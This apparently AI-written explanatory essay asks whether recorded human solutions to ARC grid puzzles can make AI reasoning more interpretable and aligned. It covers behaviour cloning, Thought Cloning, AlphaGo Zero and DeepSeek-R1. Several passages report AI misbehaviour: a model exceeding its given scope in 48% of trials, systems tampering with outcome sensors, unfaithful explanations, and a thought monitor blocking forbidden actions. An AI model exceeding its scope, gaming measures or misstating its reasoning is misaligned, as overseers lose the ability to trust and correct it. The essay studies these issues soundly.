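# Can Recorded Human Solutions to Abstract Puzzles Make AI Reasoning More Interpretable and Better Aligned?

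## Background: the puzzles, the recordings and the two goals

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019 to test whether machines can reason about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver must infer the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Most people can do this without much trouble. AI systems did badly at it for about five years, and during that time several research groups began to record how people solve the puzzles, including which cell a person coloured first, which shape they moved and how they put the rule into words. A time-ordered record of what a person did or said while solving a puzzle is called a human trace, or a "trajectory" in some papers.

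Researchers disagree about what the traces are useful for. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ARCTraj*, present theirs as a basis for AI whose reasoning is closer to people's and easier to explain. Some doubt that the steps people take suit a machine, and others would use the traces only to examine AI systems, not to train them.

### The puzzles

In the ARC puzzle coded 23b5c85d, each input grid holds several solid rectangles of different sizes on a plain background, and the output is a much smaller grid containing only the smallest rectangle. Solvers are not told this rule and have to work it out from the examples. The rectangle in the answer changes colour and position from one example to the next, which rules out "take the red one" or "take the one at the top", but it is always the smallest. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right.

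Kim and colleagues define the general problem formally. A puzzle supplies K example pairs, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)}, and a test input x. A solver is a function f that takes D and x and returns a predicted output ŷ = f(D, x). This is hard because K is small, usually around three according to *ARC-AGI-1*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the puzzles and runs a competition on them. Standard machine learning fits a function to thousands of examples or more, so a solver with only three pairs must get most of what it needs from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues therefore allow f a third, optional input, which they call auxiliary knowledge. Human traces are one candidate for this input, and much of the dispute is about whether to use them.

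The examples supply different information in different puzzles. Of the 400 puzzles in ARC's training set, Kim and colleagues count 266 in which every colour of the answer already appears in the test input. The other 134 also need colours from the example outputs. Puzzle 23b5c85d is one of the 266, since its answer is a piece cut out of the input.

Chollet built the corpus because he objected to how the field measured progress. Deep learning systems had become very good at narrow tasks they had trained on heavily, but this revealed little about whether they could handle something new. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill from little information, whereas most tests measured how well it performed a skill it already had. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule and only a few examples. Some puzzles are also secret, because a system that has already seen a puzzle and its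 answer proves very little by solving it. The original corpus has 400 training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles, and ARC Prize also keeps two sets of 100 out of public view, one for testing commercial models and one for the competition.

### Three ways to record a solver

The recordings differ in what counts as a step. Suppose that in 23b5c85d the smallest rectangle is green and measures three cells by three.

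A pixel-level edit is a logged step that recolours individual cells. H-ARC, one of the larger sets of human traces, consists mostly of such edits. Kim and colleagues describe each action as merging the choice of a cell with the change of its colour. Someone who fills an empty three-by-three answer grid by hand would leave nine entries, each recording that one cell was turned green. The log contains no rectangle and no comparison of sizes, so a reader has to guess at both.

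An object-level action is a logged step that moves, rotates, flips, copies or pastes a whole shape. ARCTraj records these actions through a web interface called O2ARC, which groups touching cells of the same colour into objects and lets the user confirm the grouping by selecting one. Each entry stores the type of action, the object, the operation, the state of the grid and the time. For puzzle 23b5c85d, the whole trace could be four entries: select the green rectangle, copy it, paste it into the answer grid, and submit. This shows that the person treated the rectangle as one object, but not why she picked it.

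The reason may appear in a description, which a person speaks while working or writes down. LARC, a dataset of natural-language explanations, contains written descriptions. A description for this puzzle might be "Find the rectangle that covers the fewest cells and give only that rectangle as the answer." This makes the rule explicit but, as Kim and colleagues point out about LARC, leaves out the details of the individual actions.

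### Learning from a trace

The simplest way to train on such recordings is behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict the next action in recorded demonstrations. Kim and colleagues store a trace as a chain of triples (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which give the grid before a step, the action, and the grid after it. Behaviour cloning adjusts the parameters θ of a model π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum of −log π_θ(a_t | s_t, D) over all recorded steps. This trains the model to match what the person did at each step, whether or not it was a good idea. In Kim and colleagues' formulation of reinforcement learning on the same data, the reward is 1 when the grid matches the correct output and 0 otherwise, so any sequence of actions that produces the correct grid is rewarded, including sequences no person would use.

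A model that has cloned the steps for puzzle 23b5c85d may well solve a new variant of it, with rectangles in new colours and positions. Transfer to unseen puzzles means solving puzzles whose rule did not occur in training, such as a puzzle that requires repairing a broken symmetrical pattern when no training puzzle involved symmetry. Solving new variants is useful, but it is weak evidence of transfer, which is what Chollet designed ARC to test.

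### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an AI system arrives at its output. The term covers two properties that are easy to confuse: producing steps a person can read, and giving a faithful explanation. An explanation is faithful if its account of the system's steps matches what actually produced the answer, rather than merely sounding right.

A model's explanation of its answer can be easy to read and fit all the evidence, yet be false. Suppose a model returns the correct rectangle for puzzle 23b5c85d and says, "I compared the rectangles and chose the smallest," when it actually counted the cells of each colour and cropped out the rarest colour. The two procedures pick the same rectangle whenever every rectangle has its own colour, so they could give different answers only on a grid where rectangles share a colour. For example, if a grid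 had red rectangles of 6 and 20 cells and a blue one of 12, the smallest rectangle would be red but the rarest colour would be blue.

Both properties matter to the hopes for human traces. Kim and colleagues call their dataset interpretable, meaning that a person can replay the recordings and see what happened. They also expect future solvers trained with cues from the recordings to show intermediate steps that reveal the reasons for their answers. This second claim is about the solvers, and it holds only if the explanation is faithful.

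### Alignment

Alignment also has two meanings here. Cognitive alignment is similarity between how a model and people represent and solve a problem. Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what the people it serves want. Papers on human traces mostly use the word in the cognitive sense. For Kim and colleagues, an aligned solver is one whose internal reasoning resembles human strategies, in that it attends to the same regions as people and breaks the problem up as they do.

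Developers of commercial systems usually mean something else by "alignment". In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model and points to better understanding of what users intend. As support, it cites a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the scope it was given. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. These are OpenAI's own figures from a single evaluation, but they illustrate that intent alignment concerns conduct. A model could score perfectly on such a test while solving grid puzzles in a way no human would recognise, and a model that crops rectangles just as people do could still delete files it was told to keep.

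### Where AI stands on ARC

The original corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1. It remained difficult for AI systems until December 2024, when OpenAI's experimental o3-preview scored 75% with a small computing budget and 87% with a larger one. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but makes the puzzles harder. The best score on the private puzzles was 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition results of 4 December 2026. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports the same score and adds that the system ran without internet access. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

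ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, instead consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as fully solvable by people, meaning that at least two testers out of about ten beat each one. On one public game, only 2 of 14 succeeded. The score depends on both completion and the number of actions taken, and a system reaches 100% when it finishes every level in no more actions than the median person who completed it.

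GPT-6 Astra has two scores on this test, both from September 2026: 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries over only the model's visible notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for the model, which preserve its internal reasoning state between requests and compress long histories so that earlier work stays available. The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that does not explain the gap. With reasoning effort set to "none" under both harnesses, Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. OpenAI made the same point about an earlier model in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings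 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*.

According to the December figures that Faisal reports, later models show the same pattern. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a small news site and do not appear in the winning team's press release.

| Model | Reported (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
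| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not given | Faisal |

None of these numbers shows how a system got its answers. Scoring on the first two versions compares a finished grid with the correct one, so a model that counted colours in 23b5c85d would score as well as one that compared sizes. Prior exposure may also raise scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the 2025 competition, linked the performance of leading models to how much of the relevant knowledge their training had covered, and concluded that this leads to new forms of benchmark contamination. ARC-AGI-3 does count actions, and with the adapter, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer per level than the median human. It therefore can't have been retracing typical human play move by move, but the count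 doesn't show how it chose its moves.

The adapter makes the question harder to answer because it preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize cannot see. The set-up with the highest scores is therefore the one an outside examiner can read least. Under the Standard harness, an examiner can at least read the notes, which Astra writes in a dense shorthand of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of moves. A patient reader can follow the notes, but cannot tell from them or from the score whether they faithfully record the computation that picked the moves.

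## The case for training AI on human traces

An examiner who reads Astra's notes has to guess how they relate to the computation behind its moves. People who favour training on human traces hope to avoid that guesswork by choosing the steps in advance. They would record how people solve the puzzles, train a model on the recordings, and end up with a solver whose steps people already know how to follow. Most of this case comes from Kim and colleagues and their ARCTraj dataset. Kim and Kim (2024), in *System 2 Reasoning for Human-AI Alignment*, add the link to alignment, and both of them also worked on ARCTraj. Together, the two papers make an argument with five claims:

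1. A few input-output pairs fit many different rules, so a solver that sees only the pairs has too little to go on.
2. A human trace shows the intermediate steps between input and output, which the pairs hide.
3. A model trained on traces will take similar steps.
4. People can read those steps, because they are the kind of steps people take.
5. A model that reasons as people do will generalise, and behave, as people expect.

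Earlier solvers often used program synthesis, a search for a program that turns every example input into its output. Kim and colleagues attribute its weak results to how little the examples help in building the program. Language models propose better candidates but still have an enormous number to search. Kim and colleagues argue that logs of people solving the puzzles contain the steps between input and output that the examples leave out.

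Kim and colleagues only partly support the claim that a model will pick up the steps. They report that solvers do better with cues from the traces, but a solver can get more answers right without working any more like a person. They also concede that most solvers so far reproduce recorded actions without modelling the intentions behind them. The remaining two claims are closer to assumptions. They expect solvers to be as readable as the recordings they learn from. They also expect human-like reasoning to generalise, but give no separate argument for this.

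Now that ARC-AGI-1 is nearly solved, the better reason to want human traces is that they might make a solver's steps readable and its behaviour predictable. Raising scores would be reason enough if a lack of guidance still stopped machines from solving ARC.

### What an intermediate grid can rule out

A three-by-three answer grid has a billion possible colourings, since each of its nine cells can take any of ten colours. For each colouring, there is a rule that fits all the examples and produces that answer. Most of these rules would be absurd, but the examples alone do not exclude them. An intermediate grid can exclude some.

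Kim and colleagues use puzzle c0f76784 as an illustration. Its input contains hollow squares, and the solver has to fill each one with a colour that depends on its size. Suppose that in the examples small squares get pink, medium ones orange and large ones light blue. Suppose also that the test grid has a small square in the top left corner, a medium and a large one in the middle, and a second small one in the bottom right corner. Several candidate rules might fit the examples:

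- Colour each square by its size.
- Colour the squares by position, from left to right, if the smaller squares in the examples happen to sit further left.
- Go through the grid cell by cell in reading order, and colour each enclosed cell according to how many cells its border encloses.

Suppose many people solving the puzzle pass through a grid in which both small squares are pink and the other two are still empty. An intermediate grid that many solvers reach is called a popular state. This one counts against the position rule, which would give different colours to squares in opposite corners, but the finished answer would have excluded that rule anyway. The intermediate grid also counts against the cell-by-cell procedure, because a solver working in reading order would reach the middle squares before the one at the bottom right. No input-output pair could show this, since the procedure produces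 exactly the same finished grid as colouring by size.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, though. People may have filled both small squares first just to avoid switching colours. The grid also fits both "colour by size" and "colour by rank, with the smallest in the grid always pink". These rules give the same colours whenever all three sizes are present, but would give different colours on a grid with only medium and large squares.

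Another difficulty is that the intermediate grid exists only because someone has already solved this puzzle while an interface logged the moves. A solver working on a new puzzle has no such log, so the traces can help only if something in them carries over from the puzzles people have solved.

### Auxiliary knowledge and its three cues

Kim and colleagues mean the solver's optional third input, auxiliary knowledge, to hold this general content. They write it A, and their solver looks for the most probable output grid given everything it has:

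ŷ = argmax over y′ of P(y′ | D, x, A)

Here y′ ranges over candidate grids, D contains the example pairs, and x is the test input. In an earlier draft, Kim and colleagues treated A as a required input. They build A from three cues: where people select, where their colours come from, and which intentions they share.

The cue about selection compares two distributions over the cells of the grid. One, p_sel(i, j), is the share of people's selections that fall on the cell in row i and column j. The other, p_obj(i, j), spreads the same total over the regions that objects occupy. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

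Bias = KL(p_sel ‖ p_obj) = Σ p_sel(i, j) · log [p_sel(i, j) / p_obj(i, j)]

Kim and colleagues read a high value as a sign of scattered, exploratory selection and a low value as a sign of focus on the objects that matter for the solution. Whether this holds depends on what p_obj includes. The smallest-rectangle puzzle, 23b5c85d, has rectangles of 9, 15 and 48 cells, 72 in all. If p_obj covers all three rectangles evenly, a person who selects evenly across them has a bias of zero, while someone who selects only the smallest has a bias of log₂(72/9), or 3 bits. The more focused solver then gets the higher score, which contradicts Kim and colleagues' reading.

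If p_obj covers only the correct rectangle, the measure ranks the two people correctly, but a single selection outside the rectangle makes the sum infinite unless every cell gets a small minimum value. Computing the measure also requires the answer, which a solver facing a new puzzle doesn't have. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring dispersion separately by entropy, which ranks the two people correctly, at about 3.2 bits for the focused one and 6.2 for the wanderer.

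The earlier draft's version of this cue seems better suited to new puzzles. It gave the probability that a person selects cell p as σ(w·v(p) + b), where σ is the logistic function and v(p) lists features such as the cell's colour contrast and its distance from the nearest edge. Researchers would fit w and b to the logs. The fitted model could then predict where people would look in a grid nobody has seen, while the divergence only scores selections that people have already made.

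For colours, each logged paint action includes a colour c_t and a selected region S_t. A source function assigns the colour to its probable origin:

src(c_t) ∈ {example inputs, example outputs, test input}

In c0f76784, if the outlines in the test grid are all grey, the fill colours must come from the example outputs. The origin is often less clear, because one colour may appear in several grids. ARCTraj does not log where a person got a colour, so src is an estimate. A second function, ψ, maps the selected region to a role such as "object" or "background", so that a solver could learn that a colour belongs to a kind of region even when the particular colours change. In the earlier draft, Kim and colleagues also proposed adding the source to the solver's commands, so that fill(colour) would become fill(colour, source). A reader could then check each colour against its stated origin, which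 would make the solver's reasoning easier to interpret.

An intention, in this framework, is a pair I_t = (S_t, op_t) of a selected region and the operation a person applied to it, such as painting the inside of the top left square. When the same pair recurs across people solving the same puzzle, it counts as a shared intention. The overlap between two solvers a and b is the number of pairs they have in common, divided by the number of distinct pairs either of them used:

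Sim(I_a, I_b) = |I_a ∩ I_b| / |I_a ∪ I_b|

Suppose solver a fills the four squares of c0f76784 with four actions, one per square. Solver b does the same for the first three but paints the large square in three horizontal strips. They share three of seven distinct pairs, a score of 0.43, although both presumably had the same idea. The score also ignores the order of the actions. Before comparing, Kim and colleagues normalise the pairs for scale and rotation. Taken literally, this would treat the interiors of small, medium and large squares as the same region, even though a square's size decides its colour in c0f76784.

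Groups of similar pairs then form templates such as "select-paint" or "mirror-extend", which Kim and colleagues see as reusable pieces of human reasoning. These templates are the part of A most likely to help with a new puzzle, because they are not tied to a particular grid.

The cues are currently more of a research programme than a working method. Kim and colleagues say that most solvers still use the traces as extra demonstrations, and that nobody has established how the cues should interact with a solver's architecture.

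### From abstract reasoning to alignment

ARCTraj is mostly about cognitive alignment, while Kim and Kim's position paper also addresses alignment with what people want from AI systems. The paper starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. Kim and Kim argue that large language models are good at System 1 thinking but poor at System 2 thinking, and that AI systems need System 2 thinking to be both generally capable and alignable with human objectives.

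They divide System 2 reasoning into two abilities. Generality is the average probability that a model solves a new task, across tasks T_1, …, T_N, given its existing knowledge K, or (1/N) Σ P(T_i | K). Adaptivity is the same average when each task comes with its own changing conditions E_i, or (1/N) Σ P(T_i | K, E_i). These abilities matter for alignment because a model has to apply human wishes to situations nobody foresaw. A household robot that has learnt not to put wet cups on the wooden table should work out that the piano is off limits too, and should adjust when the owner buys a glass table. ARC tests both abilities on a small scale, since every puzzle has a new rule.

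The argument is plausible but incomplete. A robot that cannot generalise will not respect its owner's wishes in a new room, however well it behaved in the old one. But both formulas measure success at tasks and leave out the owner's wishes, so a system could score highly on both while pursuing something its owner would hate. Generality and adaptivity seem necessary for following human intent, but they give little reason to expect it.

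Kim and Kim's account of the field is also out of date. They put the best models at around 15% on ARC-AGI-2, but the winner of the 2026 competition scored far higher. If high ARC scores indicate the kind of reasoning that makes a system alignable, today's leading systems should be noticeably easier to align than those of 2024, and researchers can now check whether they are.

Human traces are a small part of the paper. Kim and Kim recommend three research directions: symbolic representations, reasoning that improves through feedback, and adapting to each puzzle at test time. They include traces under symbolic representations, as one option alongside hand-built graphs, special-purpose programming languages and compressed internal codes. Traces are attractive because a model could learn concepts such as grouping objects or completing a symmetry from what people do, without a researcher writing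 them down. Kim and Kim want researchers to study a model's intermediate reasoning as well as its final answers, and they see ARC puzzles with human traces as good material for that.

### Supervising the process

The idea of training on steps is older than ARCTraj and does not depend on grid puzzles. Process supervision is training that rewards or imitates the steps of a solution, not only its final answer. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post for Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They contrast building a system from understandable sub-tasks and supervising each reasoning step with optimising a system end to end on final results. Their example of well-founded trust in a process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because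 they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

One argument for training on process rather than outcomes is that many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or choosing a policy, don't produce outcomes in time to train on. This argument does not apply to ARC, where anyone with the answer can check a grid in a second.

The other reason is safety. Any measure of outcomes is a proxy that cannot fully separate good results from results that only seem good. As systems become more capable, they may find it easier to tamper with the measure, for instance by compromising the sensors that report the results, than to do the work. There would be less room for this if people understood the role of each component and had built it to fill that role. The post calls the result "safety by construction". The colour-counting solver in ARC is a harmless example of a similar problem, which supervising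 the solver's steps might catch.

Human traces supply step-by-step targets, so behaviour cloning on them is a form of process supervision. It falls short of what Ought has in mind, however, because a single neural network chooses all the moves, and Stuhlmüller and Byun accept that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent on the inside. The cloned solver's moves are readable, but training supervises only actions such as selecting, copying and pasting a rectangle, not the reason for choosing that rectangle.

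One system that learns from ARCTraj is ARCLE, an environment that treats ARC as a sequence of editing moves. It first clones the human actions and then continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards only a completely correct grid. Stuhlmüller and Byun warn that when developers start with a meaningful breakdown of the task and then optimise the whole for an overall score, the parts gradually lose their meaning. A solver trained this way could start with human-like moves and drift away from them during reinforcement learning.

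Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that outcome-based systems have tended to replace process-based ones. In vision and language, end-to-end training replaced hand-designed structure because it worked much better. They hope that process-based systems could include a safeguard, with one component rejecting any change that makes another harder to understand. A commenter on the post doubted this, since the people maintaining such a system would face strong pressure to optimise for results and have little reason to keep the safeguard. The objection seems right to me for ARC in particular, where a public leaderboard rewards only correct grids.

 

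### Cloning thoughts as well as actions

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, ran an experiment on a version of the idea in which the model learns from thoughts as well as actions. Their training data pairs each action with a sentence that states the thought behind it. The model has two parts. A Thought Generator reads the mission, the observations so far and its own earlier thoughts, and writes the next thought. An Action Generator reads the mission, the observations and that thought, and picks an action. Training minimises the sum over time steps t of

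−α log π_u(th_t | m, o_1…o_t, th_1…th_{t−1}) − log π_l(a_t | m, o_1…o_t, th_t)

where m is the mission, o_t the observation, th_t the recorded thought and a_t the recorded action. The first term penalises the model for departing from the recorded thought, and the second for departing from the recorded action. The weight α was 2. Without the first term and the thoughts, what remains is behaviour cloning.

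The experiments used BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms with locked doors and coloured objects. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch in front of it and must complete missions such as putting a key next to the blue ball and then picking up the green key. Over five runs, Thought Cloning learnt faster than behaviour cloning and performed better at the end of training. It also beat a control with the same architecture but no training on thoughts, and behaviour cloning with twice as much data, so neither a larger network nor more examples explains the result.

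The advantage grew as missions became longer and more complex than those in training. On the hardest missions, agents given correct thoughts performed almost perfectly, which suggests that the thoughts steered the actions and that planning was the weak point. But these harder missions still combined the same four kinds of task, so they resemble new variants of familiar puzzles more than puzzles with unseen rules.

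Hu and Clune make three claims about safety and interpretability. First, developers can find faults by reading an agent's thoughts. Hu and Clune did this when an early agent kept repeating a mistaken plan. Its thoughts showed that it had practised only with correct plans, so they changed the training. Second, people can steer an agent by replacing its thoughts. Third, a monitor can stop the agent when a thought shows that it plans something forbidden, a method they call Precrime Intervention. They tested this with three arbitrary prohibitions: touching red items, picking up balls, and picking up the object the agent had been sent to get. It removed almost all violations without changing the model's weights.

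The monitor worked because the agent stated nearly every action, other than moving around, in its thoughts before taking it, even on unfamiliar missions. But the "human thoughts" it learnt from were synthetic. Hu and Clune took a hand-coded program that solves BabyAI, used fixed rules to translate its internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore", and generated a million demonstrations, with some random noise added. The thoughts in these data match the actions because both come from the same program. When people think aloud, their words are not guaranteed to match their actions, because they skip steps and may explain a choice after making it. The agent also had no reason to hide a plan, since nothing in its training rewarded concealment.

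Hu and Clune presented the experiment as a proof of concept and hoped to move on to large collections of videos in which people talk while they act. They warned that an agent could inherit human flaws from such data, including false but persuasive rationalisations, and that the method is not a complete safety solution.

The simplest way to use ARCTraj is behaviour cloning, the method that Thought Cloning outperformed. But ARCTraj logs contain actions and grids, not thoughts, so anyone applying Thought Cloning to them would first have to work out from the actions what each person was thinking. Shared intentions are an attempt to infer a small part of that thinking.

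## The case that human steps will not carry over to machines

Behaviour cloning and Thought Cloning assume that a person's way of solving a problem is worth copying. There are three reasons to doubt this for machines. Machines often do better with methods they find themselves, a copied procedure can fail after one small mistake, and the steps people take suit human limits that machines do not share. Much of the evidence comes from Go, mathematics and simulated control tasks, so it applies to ARC only as far as those problems resemble grid puzzles.

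### Methods that machines find for themselves

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Some chess researchers had encoded human understanding of the game, but it was deep search that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. According to Sutton, the built-in knowledge helped in the short term each time and then held progress back.

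Sutton names objects and symmetries among the ideas that researchers should stop building into their systems. This objection seems to apply to ARCTraj, whose interface groups cells into objects and whose proposed templates include "mirror-extend". But Sutton objects to knowledge that researchers write in by hand. A model trained on traces learns from data, and learning is one of the two methods he recommends, along with search. He also wants agents that can discover things as people do, and a trace is at least a partial record of someone discovering a rule.

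The objection is stronger as a point about supply. Computing power gets cheaper every year, but a person has to solve each recorded puzzle. ARCTraj holds 10,672 trajectories. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, generated 4.9 million practice games in about three days, or more than 11,000 every ten minutes.

AlphaGo Zero learnt without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability p_a for each move a, plus an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network, which yields a better set of move probabilities, π_a. When the game ends, z records the winner as +1 or −1. Training minimises

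(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves and the last term discourages large parameters θ. The middle term is a close relative of the behaviour cloning loss. Cloning would put all the weight of π on the move a person played, whereas AlphaGo Zero takes π from its own search.

Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as the self-taught one, on moves from human games. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set, more than earlier systems had, and at first it was the stronger player. The self-taught network defeated it within 24 hours of training, despite being worse at predicting human moves. This weakens the case for cloning ARC traces, because behaviour cloning optimises agreement with the recorded action.

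After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also used hand-designed input features, so the result does not isolate the effect of starting from human play.

Go also suits this approach unusually well. AlphaGo Zero was given the complete rules, could simulate any sequence of moves, and received the result of every game. In an unseen ARC puzzle, the solver has to find the rule and has no opponent to practise against.

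DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a closer comparison because it learnt from questions with checkable answers, much like ARC's training puzzles. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explains, its developers started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A response earned a reward r_i for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Training then made a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

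A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

This formula does not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, often after writing "wait".

### Human-written and machine-written solutions

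In explaining this success, DeepSeek directly criticizes human traces. Solutions that people write down often omit reflection and checking, so they may be poor targets for a model to imitate, even when they are correct. The same could be true of an ARC log in which someone worked out the rule in her head and then took four actions.

Its evidence for this is suggestive. To build R1, a more readable successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples with a conversational, "human-aligned" style of thinking. At that stage the model scored 59.0% on AIME and 58.0% on the Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 77.9% and 88.1% for R1-Zero. More reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 79.8% in the finished model, but the olympiad score reached only 78.8%.

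These figures do not show that human-written solutions teach models worse than machine-written ones. DeepSeek attributes the early drop to the small number of examples. The early checkpoint had also had far less reinforcement learning than R1-Zero, and "human-aligned" describes the style of the examples without specifying who or what wrote them. DeepSeek also found that smaller models improved after training on R1's solutions, but it compared them with their own earlier versions. A clean test would train copies of one model on either human or machine solutions to the same questions, then compare them on new questions. The experiment with two Go networks comes closest, and the network trained on machine-made targets did better.

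### How one slip leads to another

A second problem, specific to imitation, is that a cloned model trains only on situations that the demonstrators got into. When it acts on its own, its mistakes lead it into situations they never faced, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

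Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let J(π*) be the demonstrator's expected total cost and J(π) the clone's. If the clone departs from the demonstrator with average probability ε, measured on situations the demonstrator gets into, then

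J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The square comes from the worst case, in which all the error falls on the first step. An average error of ε over T steps totals Tε, so the clone has a Tε chance of going wrong at once. After that it may be wrong at all T steps, and multiplying the chance by T gives T²ε. When the errors are spread evenly, the same reasoning gives about half as much. Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach the full bound.

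For ARC, T depends on what counts as an action. Kim and colleagues report 208,721 actions in ARCTraj's 10,672 trajectories, which is about 20 each, or about 8 without the selections. Suppose that a clone departs from the human action 2% of the time, independently at each step. Its chance of a clean run is 0.98 to the power of T:

| Actions in the solution | Chance of no slip | Extra cost the bound allows | Expected slips if they did not compound |
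|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 67% | 8.0 | 0.40 |

Puzzle c0f76784, where the solver fills hollow squares with colours according to their size, shows how one mistake can lead to another. The test grid has two small squares that should both be pink. Suppose the clone paints the first one orange. In every correct recording the two small squares have the same colour, so the clone may have learnt to match them and would then paint the second one orange too. If nobody in the recordings made this mistake, the clone also has no example of how to fix it.

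The recordings are sparse enough for this to happen easily. ARCTraj contains 33,608 distinct grids, or about 84 per puzzle, and fewer than half occur in more than one trajectory. But not every departure from the recorded steps is an error. Someone who paints the bottom square first reaches the same answer as someone who starts at the top. ARCTraj also logs undo actions, so it includes some examples of people backing out of mistakes.

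Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The clone acts on its own, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and the clone retrains on the old and new data. With enough repetitions, and if the expert can recover from a bad move within a few steps, the extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T². They tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. For ARC, people would have to look at the clone's flawed grids and show how they would continue from there. No existing log of people solving puzzles from scratch contains this data. Reinforcement learning after cloning, as in ARCLE, also gives the model practice on its own mistakes.

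More recent theory makes the quadratic bound look less alarming. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one that minimises −log π(a | s). If one network handles all the steps, the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the total reward cannot exceed R, then the clone's shortfall is at most of the order of

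R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent. T does not appear at all. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. An ARC solver that earns 1 for the correct grid and 0 otherwise has R = 1, which suits the theorem well.

Its other conditions suit ARC less well. It requires a network that can in principle represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and its guarantees are weaker when the demonstrator's choices vary between runs, as they do when many people record solutions to the same puzzle.

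For unseen puzzles, the per-step error rate ε may matter more than the length of the solution. A rate of 2% is plausible on new variants of a trained puzzle, but neither theorem guarantees that it will stay that low when the rule changes. If it rose to 20%, a ten-action solution would have only an 11% chance of containing no errors, and a four-action solution would have a 41% chance.

### Steps that suit a person with a mouse

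People can hold only a few things in mind, they look at one part of a grid at a time, and in O2ARC they work with a mouse. A neural network can process every cell at once, so there is little reason for it to work one object at a time. Steps that make a puzzle easier for a person may not help it.

Some of ARCTraj's contents fit this description. About 60% of the logged actions are selections, which mark a region without changing the grid. People need them to tell the interface what to paint or move. Researchers who train on ARCTraj already discard many of these steps. To prepare the data for ARCLE, they keep only the operations and the object each one affects. For the Decision Transformer, a model that treats solving a puzzle as predicting a sequence, they keep only the operations.

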